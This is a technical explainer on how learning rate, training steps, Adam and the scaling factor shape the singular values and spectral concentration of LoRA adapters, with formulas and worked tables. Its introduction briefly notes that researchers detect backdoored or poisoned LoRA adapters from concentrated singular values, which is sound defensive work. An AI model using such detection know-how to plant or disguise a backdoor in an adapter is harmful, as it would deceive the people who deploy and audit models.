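# How learning rate and training length shape the leading singular values of LoRA adapters

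## LoRA adapters and the measures of their size, shape and direction

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient way to fine-tune a large neural network. It keeps the network's existing weights fixed and trains only a small set of new numbers, the adapter, whose effect is added to that of the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA* and reported that for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, it could shrink the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files that small are easy to share and analyse. Anyone who has the file can work out how strongly the adapter acts on the model, and in how many directions, without running the model.

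An adapter's leading singular value is roughly the most that the adapter can stretch any input. Suppose that, of two adapters for the same base model, one has a leading singular value three times the other's, and that this value also makes up more of its total. That adapter may have learned something stronger or narrower, or whoever trained it may simply have chosen a higher learning rate or trained for longer. Telling these explanations apart requires some care about what each number measures. Security researchers already use such measures to infer what an adapter has learned. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) treats concentrated singular values as the mark of a hidden trigger, while in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) plain measures of size were enough to separate poisoned adapters from clean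 ones.

### The adapter product

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists largely of weight matrices. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts all mn entries of W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second matrix to it:

W_tuned = W + ΔW, where ΔW = γBA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The adapter's rank, r, is much smaller than m or n. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, the two factors together contain about 131,000 numbers, while W contains nearly 17 million. The singular values discussed below are those of the adapter product, ΔW.

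Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so ΔW is zero when training begins and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Every non-zero singular value of the trained ΔW therefore arises during training, although the random starting values of A still have some influence on which input directions the adapter uses.

The factor γ is fixed, usually at α/r, where α is a constant the user picks. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, mostly set α to 2r, which makes γ equal to 2 at every rank. They also tried α = 8, which makes γ equal to 1 at rank 8 and 1/8 at rank 64. If the adapter's singular values are computed from BA without γ, they will therefore be wrong by a constant factor. Hu and colleagues note that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate when one trains with the Adam optimizer and scales the initial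 values to match. So two adapters trained at the same nominal learning rate but with different α may not have had the same training.

### Learning rate, steps and Adam

At each training step, the optimizer slightly adjusts every trainable number using the gradient, which shows how the model's error on a small batch of examples would respond to a change in each number. The learning rate, η, sets the scale of these adjustments and rarely stays constant during training. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for example, use a linear schedule that raises the rate during the first 6% of training and then lowers it. The summed learning rate, which is the total of the learning rates over all steps, is a rough measure of how much training an adapter received. If the rate rises linearly from zero to its peak and then falls linearly back to zero, the sum is half the peak rate times the number of steps.

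Nearly all the LoRA experiments discussed here use Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For each trainable parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v, and changes the parameter by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so the update stays the same. The size of the update is usually at most about η.

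### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ1·u1v1ᵀ + σ2·u2v2ᵀ + … + σr·urvrᵀ

Each piece of the singular value decomposition multiplies the input's component along a unit vector v by the singular value σ and outputs the result along another unit vector u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. By convention, the singular values are numbered in descending order, so σ1 is the largest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values for each weight matrix it changes, and this list is called its spectrum.

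Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues keep the computation small by finding the singular values of BA without building the full matrix. They factor B and A separately, each into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a small square matrix, and then multiply the two square matrices. The resulting r × r matrix has the same non-zero singular values as BA.

An adapter file holds a separate product for every weight matrix that the user chose to adapt, often a hundred or more, so "the leading singular value of the adapter" is a summary of many values. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes its measures for each matrix and averages the results. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at four matrices in a single layer. A change confined to a few matrices could be clear in one of these summaries and undetectable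 in the other.

### Size and shape

Two measures of size are in common use. The leading singular value σ1 is the most that ΔW can stretch an input of unit length; mathematicians also call it the spectral norm, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) does. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and it equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, an identity that *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) records:

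‖ΔW‖_F = √(σ1² + σ2² + … + σr²)

The Frobenius norm is at least σ1 and at most √r times σ1. It grows when any singular value grows, whereas σ1 measures only the strongest direction.

Measures of shape describe how unevenly the singular values divide up their total. The simplest is the top share:

top share = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + … + σr)

It runs from 1/r, when all values are equal, to 1, when only one is non-zero. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, use the whole spectrum instead. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives a set of proportions p1 to pr, and take the exponential of the entropy of those proportions:

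effective rank = exp(−Σ pi ln pi)

They prove that this number lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, that it equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal, and that multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it. The stable rank lies between the same limits:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ1²

A high top share, a low effective rank and a low stable rank all indicate a steep spectrum, in which a few directions dominate.

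Suppose an adapter product has singular values (2, 1, 1, 1). They sum to 5, so the top share is 2/5 = 0.4. Their squares sum to 7, so the stable rank is 7/4 = 1.75. Tripling every singular value to get (6, 3, 3, 3) triples the leading value and the Frobenius norm, but leaves the top share at 6/15 = 0.4 and the stable rank at 63/36 = 1.75. The table adds three more spectra for comparison.

| Spectrum | σ1 | Frobenius norm | Top share | Stable rank | Effective rank, from values | Effective rank, from squares |
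|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| (6, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 7.94 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| (3, 2, 2, 2) | 3 | 4.58 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2.18 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 3.17 | 1.84 |
| (2, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 2.87 | 2.62 |

Evidence that a spectrum is larger is therefore not evidence that it is sharper, or vice versa. The spectrum (3, 2, 2, 2) is larger than (2, 1, 1, 1) but flatter. The spectrum (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is much steeper than (2, 1, 1, 1), with the same leading value and a smaller Frobenius norm. If harder training only multiplied the adapter product by a constant greater than 1, σ1 would rise and no measure of shape would change. Experiments are needed to determine whether training does more than that.

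In the last row, the measures of shape give conflicting results. Going from (2, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 1, 0) leaves the top share unchanged. The stable rank rises, which suggests a flatter spectrum, while the effective rank falls, which suggests a steeper one. All three measures are valid, but they respond to different changes. The stable rank compares the total with the strongest direction, and a second strong direction has now appeared. The effective rank is more sensitive to the loss of a weak direction. A statement that an adapter's spectrum "became more concentrated" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure.

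The term "effective rank" can refer to different quantities. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that some mathematicians use "effective rank" or "numerical rank" for the stable rank, and *Sampling from large matrices* uses "numerical rank" this way. Papers that mean the entropy-based quantity compute it in two ways. Roy and Vetterli take proportions of the singular values, as in the formula above, while Liu and colleagues take proportions of their squares. Squaring exaggerates the differences between large and small values, so the second method never gives a higher number than the first and usually gives a lower one, as the last two columns of the table show.

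The two versions of effective rank can disagree about which of two adapters has the steeper spectrum. For example, one rank-16 adapter might have one singular value of 1 and fifteen of 0.2, while another has eight values of 1 and eight of 0. The effective rank computed from the singular values is 13.4 for the first adapter and 8 for the second, so the first looks flatter. The effective rank computed from their squares is 5.3 for the first and 8 for the second, so the first looks steeper. This happens because squaring shrinks the contribution of the many weak directions. A trend measured with one version within a single paper is still informative, but the numbers can't be compared with those from a paper that uses the other.

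### Direction

The measures so far describe the adapter alone. Two adapters can have identical spectra even if one strengthens directions that the base matrix already uses heavily and the other adds directions unlike any of those. Detecting this difference requires comparing vectors, usually with cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

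Shuttleworth and colleagues use this comparison to define intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix W is below a threshold ε. They check only the k output-side singular vectors (the u's) with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix, and add up the counts over all the weight matrices in the model. Their main results use k = 10 and a range of values for ε. They found intruder dimensions in LoRA versions of LLaMA2-7B at ranks as high as 256, and almost none in fully fine-tuned models, even with ε between about 0.6 and 0.9.

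Raising either ε or k can only increase the count, so a number of intruder dimensions means little without both settings. The definition also uses the plain cosine, which depends on the signs of the singular vectors. The SVD does not fix these signs, since flipping u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged. A vector identical to its counterpart in the base matrix except for its sign would therefore have a cosine of −1 and count as an intruder. Taking the absolute value of the cosine avoids this problem, and Shuttleworth and colleagues do so in a figure illustrating the idea.

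Intruder dimensions are properties of the fine-tuned matrix, while σ1 and the measures of shape describe the adapter product. An adapter can contain a direction very different from those in the base model and still produce no intruder among the top ten singular vectors, because the direction is too weak to rank there. The strength it needs depends on the base matrix.

In a high-dimensional space, a vector can be dissimilar to every singular vector of the base matrix at once, even when the matrix is square and full rank, so that its singular vectors span the whole space. The squares of the vector's similarities with n perpendicular directions sum to 1, so if the similarities are all equal, each is 1/√n. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that the largest similarity can go no lower than this. The minimum is 0.71 in two dimensions, but only 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A random direction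 in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a largest similarity of around 0.06, far below any threshold that researchers use.

Nearly every direction in a large space has low similarity, but an intruder dimension is notable because it also ranks among the strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix, where one would expect the base model's leading directions to remain more or less intact.

The intruder label can also cover blends of directions that the base matrix already had. An equal blend of five of the base matrix's singular vectors, for example, has a similarity of 0.45 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder at ε = 0.5. Such blends are probably uncommon among the top singular vectors, whose singular values tend to be well separated. Further down, the values are closer together, and a slight change to the matrix can thoroughly mix neighbouring vectors. This may partly explain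 why, on some datasets, Shuttleworth and colleagues count more intruder dimensions in full fine-tuning than in rank-1 LoRA once they include the last fifth of the singular vectors, though they attribute this to a rank-1 update having little room to change so many directions. Counts with a small k are therefore safer evidence that training introduced new directions.

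## How Adam turns learning rate and steps into a larger leading singular value

The adapter product BA starts at zero, so its leading singular value depends on how far training moves B and A. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, then by the chain rule the gradient for B is γGAᵀ and the gradient for A is γBᵀG.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient from each LoRA factor, so its steps shrink as the model fits its training data and the gradients get smaller. Under Adam, an entry whose gradient stays steady keeps moving by about η per step, however small that gradient is.

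Each Adam step can be approximated as η times the sign of the gradient. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) uses this approximation to work out how the best learning rate depends on an adapter's rank. Real Adam steps differ somewhat. For example, at common settings, an entry moves by about 3.2η when its gradient suddenly becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. The approximation therefore gives limits and rough estimates of size, but it can't predict the result of a particular run.

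### The first step

Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero as well, and A does not move on the first step. The gradient for B is γGA₀ᵀ, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Adam has seen only one gradient at this point, so it divides each entry by its own absolute value and only the sign is left:

B₁ = −η · sign(GA₀ᵀ)

Neither the size of the gradient nor γ affects the result. Each of the mr entries of B₁ is η or −η, so the Frobenius norm of B₁ is η√(mr). The leading singular value of B, written σ1(B), can't exceed the Frobenius norm:

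σ1(B₁) ≤ η√(mr)

σ1(B₁) reaches this limit when the sign matrix has rank one, meaning that every column is the same pattern of signs or its opposite. Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the gradient comes from a single input vector, because the gradient is then a column vector times a row vector, and so is its sign matrix. A real batch contains many tokens, whose gradients add up before Adam normalises them, so the sign matrix usually has a higher rank and σ1(B₁) falls short of the limit. If the signs were random, σ1(B₁) would be only about η(√m + √r).

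### A thousand steps

For a matrix with m = 4,096 rows, a rank-16 adapter and a constant learning rate of 0.0002, the first step can give B a leading singular value of at most 0.0002 × 256 = 0.0512. With random signs, it would be about 0.0002 × 68 = 0.0136.

Over T steps, the outcome depends on whether the steps agree with one another. If every step has the same rank-one pattern of signs, the steps simply add up:

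σ1(B) = ηT√(mr) = 51.2 after 1,000 steps

If the signs are random at every step, most of the movement cancels. Each entry follows a random walk and ends up about η√T from zero, so

σ1(B) ≈ η√T(√m + √r) = 0.43 after 1,000 steps

These idealised figures differ by a factor of about 120 for the same learning rate and number of steps. B grows in proportion to T when gradients are consistent, but in proportion to √T when they are noise. Doubling the number of steps therefore doubles the first figure but raises the second by only 41%.

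Real gradients are a mixture of the two. Suppose each entry has a favoured direction, these directions form a rank-one pattern, and each entry moves in its favoured direction on 55% of steps. On average, an entry drifts by a tenth of η per step. After 1,000 steps, the drift alone makes σ1(B) 5.1, twelve times the value from noise alone. Drift and noise would contribute equally if the share of steps in the favoured direction were just 50.4%. A slight preference can therefore dominate the leading singular value if it persists and many entries share it. Directions without such a preference grow much more slowly.

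Adam's averaging of recent gradients makes little difference to these totals. At the usual setting, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Purely random gradients mostly cancel within it, so each step is only about 0.23η long. But successive averages share many gradients, so successive steps tend to point in the same direction, which offsets their shorter length over a long run.

### Summed learning rate

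If the learning rate changes during training, the summed learning rate S takes the place of ηT, and the limit for perfectly consistent steps becomes

σ1(B) ≤ √(mr) · S

In the example above, S is 0.2 and the limit is 51.2. A cosine schedule that falls from the same peak to zero averages half the peak rate, which reduces S to 0.1 and the limit to 25.6. Chen and colleagues raise the rate linearly over the first 5% of steps and then lower it along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. That schedule averages 55% of the peak, so the limit is 28.0.

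Growth from noise depends instead on the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. The cosine schedule reduces the random-sign figure from 0.43 to 0.26, a cut of less than half. Training for 2,000 steps at 0.0001 gives the same summed learning rate, and so the same limit, as 1,000 steps at 0.0002, but random signs would give 0.30 instead of 0.43. The summed learning rate therefore predicts the consistent part of the growth well, but the part from noise less well.

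Published training recipes differ widely in the sum of their learning rates over all steps. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a best LoRA learning rate of about 0.001 for Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One pass through its 5,000 examples in batches of eight takes 625 steps, and with its cosine schedule the learning rates add up to about 0.31. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) uses 20,000 examples in batches of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005. One pass also takes 625 steps, but the sum is only 0.031. An adapter from the first recipe could be many times larger than one from the second, even if both had learned equally useful things. Counting steps or examples would not reveal this difference, because both recipes take the same number of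 steps and the second uses four times as many examples.

### From linear to quadratic growth

So far only B has moved. The leading singular value that matters is that of the product γBA, so the size of A matters too. In the initialisation that Chen and colleagues analyse, the entries of A₀ have variance 1/n. For n = 4,096 and r = 16, all sixteen singular values of A₀ then lie within about 6% of 1. While A stays close to A₀, multiplying by it hardly changes the size of B, and

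σ1(ΔW) ≈ γσ1(B)

In this regime the leading singular value is proportional to η. If an implementation initializes A with smaller entries, the product shrinks by the same factor.

A begins to move on the second step, once B is no longer zero. A's gradient is tiny at first because B is tiny, but Adam's normalisation still gives A full-sized steps. Each step can add up to η√(rn) to the leading singular value of A, which is again 0.0512 for n = 4,096. If the steps point in the same direction, A's movement matches its starting size after about 20 steps. From then on, both factors grow in proportion to ηT and their product grows in proportion to (ηT)², so doubling the learning rate quadruples the product.

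For a single input vector, the one-example idealisation gives a linear part of γηT√(mr) and a quadratic part of γη²T²r√(mn). A and B reinforce each other here because A's updates align with the direction B has already learned. The table shows both parts for the running example with γ = 1 and n = 4,096, along with the corresponding estimates for random signs.

| Steps | Linear part, steps agree | Quadratic part, steps agree | Linear part, random signs | Quadratic part, random signs |
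|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 2,621 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

With random signs, A would need about 5,400 steps to move a distance equal to its starting size, so a typical run would stay in the linear regime. The size of 2,621, which assumes that steps always agree, is unrealistic because well before that point the adapter would change the model's outputs enough to change the direction of the gradients.

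Chen and colleagues derive the same two regimes for the adapter's output on a training input. They find that, over a fixed number of steps, the change per step scales with the larger of ηγr and η²γrn. Ignoring constant factors, the second is larger when η exceeds 1/n, or about 0.00024 for n = 4,096. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the output on a training input can therefore become quadratic within a few steps, well before σ1 does, because A's movement aligns with that input, while the random A₀ is only weakly aligned with it.

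Their experiments provide an indirect test. With γ fixed at 1, the quadratic term implies that quadrupling the rank should halve the best learning rate, while the linear term implies that it should quarter it. In sweeps over several models, the best rate roughly halved in most cases, though on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it was the same at ranks 16 and 64. This suggests that well-tuned LoRA runs reach the quadratic regime. The evidence is not very precise, because neighbouring learning rates in the sweeps were a factor of two apart and the experiments compared training loss, not singular values. Runs with γ set to 1/r can't distinguish between the regimes, because the rank cancels in both terms. In such runs, Chen and colleagues found that the best rate hardly varied with rank, which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also attributes to the 1/r factor.

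At the learning rate Chen and colleagues derive for γ = 1/r, the entries of Ax grow from order 1 to order √n, which only the accumulated movement of A could cause. This seems to conflict with their description of A, which they say stays effectively at its random start because each new change to A adds little to the output.

### A formula for the variance of the product

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, derive a growth law that looks rather different. They measure size by ν, the mean squared entry of the adapter product, which equals ‖ΔW‖_F²/(mn). When B starts at zero, the entries of A₀ have variance 1/n and the scaling factor is 1, their formula reduces to

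ν ≈ (r/n) · η²s²T

where s is the typical size of an entry of G. The original notation is easy to misread: α stands for the scaling factor, and γ stands for η²s². (The main text leaves out the square on s, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

Since ν is a squared quantity, a typical entry of the product grows in proportion to η√T. This scaling for noise follows from the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula for plain gradient descent, with gradients that average zero and are independent from one step to the next. Converted to a Frobenius norm, their result is ηs√(mrT). Because Adam removes the size of the gradient, Adam with random signs gives the same expression with s set to 1, which is η√(mrT), or 1.62 in the running example.

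The formula is less useful for judging how hard an adapter was trained, because it assumes zero-mean gradients and so leaves out the consistent part of the growth, where one would expect most of the learning to be. It also covers only the linear regime. Its next term, proportional to T², vanishes when B starts at zero. Zhang and colleagues observed that A and B stayed almost the same size throughout training, but in a small network where both factors started at non-zero values. A standard LoRA adapter can't behave like that because its B starts at zero.

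### What stops the growth

As the loss approaches a minimum, the average gradient falls towards zero, and differences between batches increasingly decide the sign of each batch's gradient. Growth then slows from being proportional to T towards being proportional to √T. It may slow even more, because gradients push an entry back when it overshoots its best value. The entry then hovers around that value, and further training adds little to the adapter's size.

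Adam's steps can also shrink if the gradients fade quickly during a run, although its normalisation cancels any constant rescaling of them. At the setting that Chen and colleagues use, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs. If an entry's gradient suddenly drops to a tenth of its former size halfway through a 1,000-step run, its steps soon shrink to about 0.1η and recover only to about 0.16η by the end.

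A decaying schedule limits the growth of an adapter's leading singular value whether or not the model has converged. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the last quarter of the steps contributes only 2.5% of the summed learning rate, so the singular value will level off near the end of the run almost regardless of the gradients. The plateau alone is therefore not evidence that the adapter has finished learning.

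O'Neill and colleagues compared constant and cosine schedules on Qwen3-8B. At the same peak learning rate, the summed learning rate is about twice as large under the constant schedule. With a peak of 0.0001, the constant schedule gave a lower validation loss in all six comparisons. With a peak of 0.001, the cosine schedule gave the lower loss in all six, and at 0.003 the constant runs became unstable and ended far above their best loss. Extra summed learning rate seems to help when the rate is too low and hurt when it is already high enough. These loss measurements don't show how much larger the constant-rate adapters became.

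Weight decay usually limits this growth only slightly. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks every trainable number by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Over a whole run, this multiplies the earliest movements by about exp(−λS), where S is the summed learning rate, and later ones by something closer to 1. With λ = 0.01, the value that Chen and colleagues use, and S = 0.2, even the earliest movements shrink by only 0.2%. The effect becomes substantial as λS approaches 1. For example, 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.1 would leave B about 37% smaller than without weight decay, if every step moved B in the same direction.

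### Raising the scaling factor instead of the learning rate

Early in training, while A is still close to A₀, the adapter product is −γη times the accumulated signs times A₀, so doubling either γ or η doubles it. Kalajdzievski shows that under plain gradient descent the early product is proportional to γ²η, so doubling γ quadruples it. One factor of γ comes from the gradient and the other from multiplying BA by γ. Adam's normalisation removes the factor that comes from the gradient.

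Later in training, γ and η have different effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under Adam with B starting at zero, multiplying γ by some factor is equivalent throughout training to multiplying only B's learning rate by that factor. (The proof ignores the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, and weight decay would need a matching adjustment.) Raising η also speeds up A. This makes no difference to the product at first, since A has barely moved, but in the quadratic regime the product is proportional to γη². In the running example with steps that agree, the linear and quadratic parts add up to at most 31 after 100 steps. Doubling γ would raise this bound to 63, and doubling η would raise it to 115.

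Changing the learning rates can still have exactly the same effect as changing γ if the starting values change too, a condition Hu and colleagues include in their remark about α and the learning rate. Quadrupling γ is equivalent to doubling both learning rates and every entry of A₀. Zhang and colleagues checked this kind of equivalence in a five-layer network trained on synthetic data. Settings that their rule treats as equivalent to a scaling factor of 16 produced identical loss curves. A scaling factor of 1 with the learning rate raised fourfold produced a different curve because the starting values no longer matched.

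The experiments on language models don't separate the effect of the scaling factor γ from that of the learning rate η. Kalajdzievski found no learning rate at which a standard rank-4 adapter matched a rank-2,048 adapter with his larger γ, and argued from this that a larger γ does more than speed up learning. The best perplexity was 1.863 at rank 4 and 1.836 at rank 2,048, but the 512-fold difference in rank could explain that gap by itself. O'Neill and colleagues kept the rank at 64 and found that α = 32 gave a lower loss than 16 or 64, but they tried only one learning rate. Separating the two effects would require varying γ and η independently at a single rank and recording the singular values of the product.

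## Why the spectrum becomes uneven, and when it levels out

Steps that always agree make B much larger than steps with random signs do, and they also make its spectrum far more uneven. If every step adds the same rank-one pattern, B has one non-zero singular value and a top share of 1. If the signs are random, B's smallest singular value is about η√T(√m − √r). In the running example, the smallest is 0.38 and the largest is 0.43 after 1,000 steps, so the spectrum is almost flat and the top share is only about 0.07.

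Finished adapters tend to be closer to the steep case. In *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA*, Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith (2026) found that most singular values of a rank-16 adapter for classifying pictures of food were near zero, while a few were much larger. Across several vision and language tasks, deleting 75% to 90% of an adapter's parameters usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Consistent gradients account for some of this unevenness. Another cause is that LoRA multiplies two matrices that both grow during training.

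### How the two factors speed each other up

The adapter product is a sum of r rank-one parts, each of which is a column b of B times the matching row a of A. When training moves both slightly, the part changes by approximately

(change in b)·a + b·(change in a)

A part whose factors are already long therefore changes faster than a part whose factors are short, even if both sets of factors move the same distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this in *One Rate Is Not Enough* to explain why the parts of a single adapter grow at different speeds.

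Under plain gradient descent the effect is stronger, because the gradient for b is proportional to the length of a and vice versa. Long factors then also take longer steps. The simplest model of this has one direction, in which a and b are plain numbers, γ is 1, σ = ab, and the loss is ½(s − σ)². The target s is the singular value that would fit the task perfectly. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, gives

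db/dt = a(s − σ) and da/dt = b(s − σ)

so that dσ/dt = (a² + b²)(s − σ). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, a² + b² is 2σ, and

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The time t corresponds to the learning rate summed over training steps, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect here as doubling the number of steps.

While σ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. Growth slows as σ approaches its target s, then stops. The feedback alone widens the gap between two directions but not their ratio. If two directions have the same target and start at 0.02 and 0.01, both grow by the same percentage, and the first stays about twice as large until it nears the target. The spectrum gets steeper only if the directions also have different targets, and so grow at different rates.

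Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* that this kind of growth occurs in a fuller model. They take two base matrices whose product W₂W₁ equals one target matrix, attach a LoRA adapter to each, and train the adapters by gradient flow towards a new target. If the new target differs from the old one in a single direction, the first adapter's factors initially grow along that direction like exp(s·w₂·t), where s is the size of the required change and w₂ is the singular value of W₂ in that direction. The second adapter's factors grow like exp(s·w₁·t), where w₁ is the corresponding singular value of W₁.

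So the base weights also affect how fast an adapter grows. It grows faster if the other matrix strongly amplifies its output or input, and the proof shows that the resulting imbalance between the two adapters persists. Two adapters that contribute to the same change can therefore end up with very different leading singular values, even with the same learning rate and number of steps.

When the required change has several directions, Xu and colleagues show that each direction follows its own equation and that directions with a larger product of s and w finish growing sooner. This part of the proof requires A to start out aligned with those directions, which an ordinary random start does not ensure. Their proof for a random start covers only a change in one direction and assumes that A's starting entries are very small. They also fine-tuned the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier,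 with Adam. The adapter's singular vectors turned towards the expected directions within the first hundred steps while the adapter grew, so at least the early alignment does not depend on gradient flow.

### An example with two directions

Suppose that the task calls for singular values of 2 and 1 in two separate directions, and that both start at 0.01. The equation dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ) has an exact solution for each:

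σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/0.01 − 1)·exp(−2st))

The table gives the two values and their ratio. The last two columns give the ratio for the same targets when A starts at 1 in both directions and B starts at 0. Both A and B train in one column, while A stays fixed and only B trains in the other.

| Time t | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Ratio, equal small start | Ratio, A starts at 1 and B at 0 | Ratio, A fixed at 1 |
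|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.17 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both directions start at the same small value, and the ratio rises from 1 to a peak of about 8.1 near t = 1.4 before falling towards 2. The stronger direction grows first and nearly reaches its target while the weaker one is still small. After that, most of the remaining growth is in the weaker direction. Longer training therefore first steepens this spectrum and then flattens it, while the leading singular value rises throughout.

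The top share therefore can't show how long such an adapter trained. It is 0.73 at t = 0.5 and 0.71 at t = 3, although the leading singular value grows from 0.07 to 2.0. Someone who compared only those two adapters would miss the peak of 0.89 in between and conclude that training longer had no effect on the spectrum's shape.

The spectrum becomes steeper during training when the directions start smaller. If both directions start at 0.1, the ratio peaks at about 3.3, and if they start at 0.0001, it peaks at about 72. The final ratio is 2 in every case because it depends only on the targets.

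Standard LoRA starts with unequal factors, because B is zero and A is not. If A has size 1 in both directions, the ratio starts at 2, peaks at only about 2.55 and returns to 2. If the targets were much smaller than A's starting size, the ratio would hardly change. But a random A is much smaller than 1 along the directions that the task needs. With 16 rows and 4,096 columns, it scales any particular input direction by only about 0.06, and most of its output is unrelated to that direction. So neither column of the table describes a real adapter well, and the peak of 8.1 doesn't indicate how large the effect is in practice.

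The example also doesn't use Adam. If Adam moved each number in it by a fixed amount per step, both directions would grow equally fast whatever their targets. The ratio would stay at 1 until the weaker direction reached its target, then rise to 2 and stay there, so longer training would never flatten the spectrum. That case is also extreme, because each direction has its own trainable numbers. In a real adapter, every entry of B contributes to many directions, and the strongest of them tends to determine the sign of the entry's gradient. Adam could then favour the strongest direction even more than gradient descent does. The example proves that steepness can both rise and fall during training, but we can't use it to predict the order of events in an Adam run.

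### Gradient noise and the size of each step

In gradient flow, the learning rate affects training only through the summed learning rate. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, which gives the learning rate a second effect. Liu and colleagues study this effect in a model simple enough for proofs. The model's output depends on the squared length of Wᵀx, where x is the input and W = W₀ + BA. The labels come from a similar model with slightly different weights, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both A and B from the usual LoRA initialization.

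In this model, coherent fitting concentrates the spectrum by strengthening the directions that respond most to the task. Gradient noise, the random variation between batches, spreads the spectrum out by pushing the adapter in many directions. The effect of fitting is proportional to the learning rate, but the effect of noise is proportional to its square, so noise matters relatively more at higher learning rates.

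The square comes from the way that squared singular values add up. If a step changes B to B + ηD, then BBᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of B, changes by

η(BDᵀ + DBᵀ) + η²DDᵀ

The first term matters when D aligns with what B already contains. If the steps are purely random, it averages to zero, but the second term is never negative, so it accumulates in every direction the noise reaches.

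A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the trend. Suppose the squared singular values are 4 and 1. In each step, fitting adds 0.24η to the first and 0.02η to the second, and noise adds η² to both. At η = 0.01, the first grows by 0.063% and the second by 0.030%, so the spectrum gets steeper. At η = 0.1, the first grows by 0.85% and the second by 1.2%, so it gets flatter. The trend reverses at a learning rate of about 0.053. Both squared values grow faster at the higher rate, so an adapter can grow larger while its spectrum gets flatter.

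Liu and colleagues' main theorem shows that, after a start-up period, every update lowers the expected effective rank at a low learning rate and raises it at a high one. This holds for a long stretch of training if each rate is in a suitable range, the required change is small, and the directions differ enough in strength.

The result also depends on what the training minimises. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and training subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer. Liu and colleagues imitate this by subtracting the average error from a pair of related inputs. With this baseline, the expected effective rank falls at both learning rates.

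Subtracting the average cancels most of what the two inputs have in common but preserves their differences. In the model, suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 in the directions that the base model already uses and −0.5 in the newly useful ones. The subtraction then keeps 18% of the squared error from the directions already in use and 70% of the squared error that involves both kinds. Fitting can continue on the differences. If they account for enough of the task, the noise loses more of its relative strength, and a learning rate that would otherwise flatten the spectrum makes it steeper.

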